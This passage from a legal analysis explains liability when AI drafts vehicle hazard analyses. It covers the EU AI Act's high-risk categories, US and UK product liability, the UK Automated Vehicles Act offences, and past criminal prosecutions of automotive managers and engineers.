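AI that engineers use to design a vehicle is not part of the vehicle, so nobody submits it for type approval. It could still be high-risk if it had one of the uses listed in the act's third annex, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and critical infrastructure, but does not list product design or hazard analysis. The closest entry, on the management and operation of road traffic, would cover software that controls traffic but not software that helps engineers design a car.

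A company could bring its tool into the high-risk category by using it for a new purpose. The employment entry includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. If the drafting tool also scored each engineer's reviews and managers used the scores in appraisals, that function would probably count as high-risk. A company that tracks acceptance rates to test its process should therefore not use them in decisions about individual staff.

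According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the EU's Regulation 2026/1744 moved the Act's main deadline for the eight areas in Annex III to 2 December 2027 and other high-risk deadlines to August 2028. The human oversight duties for those eight areas did not change. The delay does not affect an ordinary drafting tool, which had no high-risk duties to postpone.

The AI Act may not guarantee engineers time to review a draft or the power to reject it. For most drafting tools, those protections have to come from the company's procedures, its safety standards and its wish to avoid liability.

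### The United States

American carmakers certify for themselves that a car meets federal safety standards, and they do not need government approval before they sell it. Their own safety work is therefore often the only detailed check before the car goes on sale. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate later and order a recall. Meeting the standards does not exempt a company from claims for compensation, although a federal standard can sometimes block a state-law claim that conflicts with it.

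In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. If the trailer crash happened there, the family would probably argue that the design was defective and that the carmaker was negligent. In many states, they would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. An expert might propose software that brakes less abruptly when a trailer is connected, and the carmaker would reply that this software could cause the car to hit more pedestrians. In some states, courts also consider whether the car was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Neither test depends on whether the oversight came from a person or an AI model.

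AI use would matter much more to the negligence claim. A jury would have to decide whether a reasonable carmaker would rely on an AI draft after a four-hour review. Published tests in which AI models rate hazards badly would help the family argue that the carmaker should have known not to. American courts already give claimants broad access to company documents, so the family could probably obtain the prompts and review logs. If those showed that managers knew about the hazard and ignored it, many states would allow punitive damages on top of compensation.

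A licensing board may have no power over the engineer who signed the HARA, because many states have an "industrial exemption" that lets manufacturers' employees work on their employer's products without a licence. An unlicensed engineer is also in a weaker position inside the company, because they can't tell a manager that signing would put their licence at risk.

### The United Kingdom

The UK now has two product liability systems. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland also has to implement the new EU directive by 9 December 2026. The rest of the UK continues to apply the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective cars but lacks the directive's new presumptions. A family in Belfast could therefore find it easier to prove its case than a family in Liverpool with the same model.

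The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds criminal offences for companies that the government authorises to put self-driving vehicles on the road or licenses to operate them without a driver. Such a company commits an offence if it gives false or misleading safety information or withholds safety information it should have provided. An individual the company nominated to answer for that information can also be guilty, as can senior managers who were complicit. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 if the offence leads to a death or serious injury. Having taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence is a defence.

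These offences would not apply to the trailer case, because emergency braking assists a human driver and does not make a car self-driving. They would matter if a company used AI to draft the safety case for a driverless taxi. If the safety case stated that engineers had searched for all foreseeable hazards when they had only checked the rows the AI generated, a prosecutor could call that statement misleading. The nominated individual would want evidence of the search before approving the safety case.

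### When individuals face prosecution

Criminal law varies more between countries than product liability does. In Germany, causing a death through negligence is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so prosecutors could investigate the engineer, the safety manager and the executive in the trailer case. To convict anyone, they would have to prove that the person failed to take proper care, could have foreseen the danger and could have prevented the death. In England, negligence has to be exceptionally bad to support a manslaughter conviction.

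Prosecutors have sometimes charged individuals over vehicle decisions. In 2002 a wheel came off a Mitsubishi truck near Tokyo and killed a pedestrian. Two former quality managers had known of similar failures but had not arranged a recall. Japanese courts convicted them and gave them suspended prison sentences, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2012. In the United States, Volkswagen engineer James Liang received 40 months in prison in 2017 for helping to cheat emissions tests, and manager Oliver Schmidt received seven years.

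In 2015, General Motors agreed to pay 900 million dollars to settle a criminal case over an ignition switch defect it had concealed from regulators, but prosecutors did not charge any of its employees.

The Mitsubishi managers had evidence of a danger and failed to act, and the Volkswagen case involved deliberate deception. An engineer who honestly fails to notice that an AI draft omits a hazard is in a very different position. The risk of prosecution grows if the engineer notices the omission and stays silent, or falsely signs a statement that they searched for hazards. A sign-off that states the limits of the review would help protect the engineer and make it hard for a manager who read it and released the car to claim ignorance.

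The new EU rules do not cover any car until 9 December 2026, so courts have not yet applied them to a crash, with or without an AI-drafted analysis. The first final judgments will probably take several years. They should be easier to find than past judgments because the directive requires EU countries to publish final appeal judgments and the European Commission to collect them in a public database.
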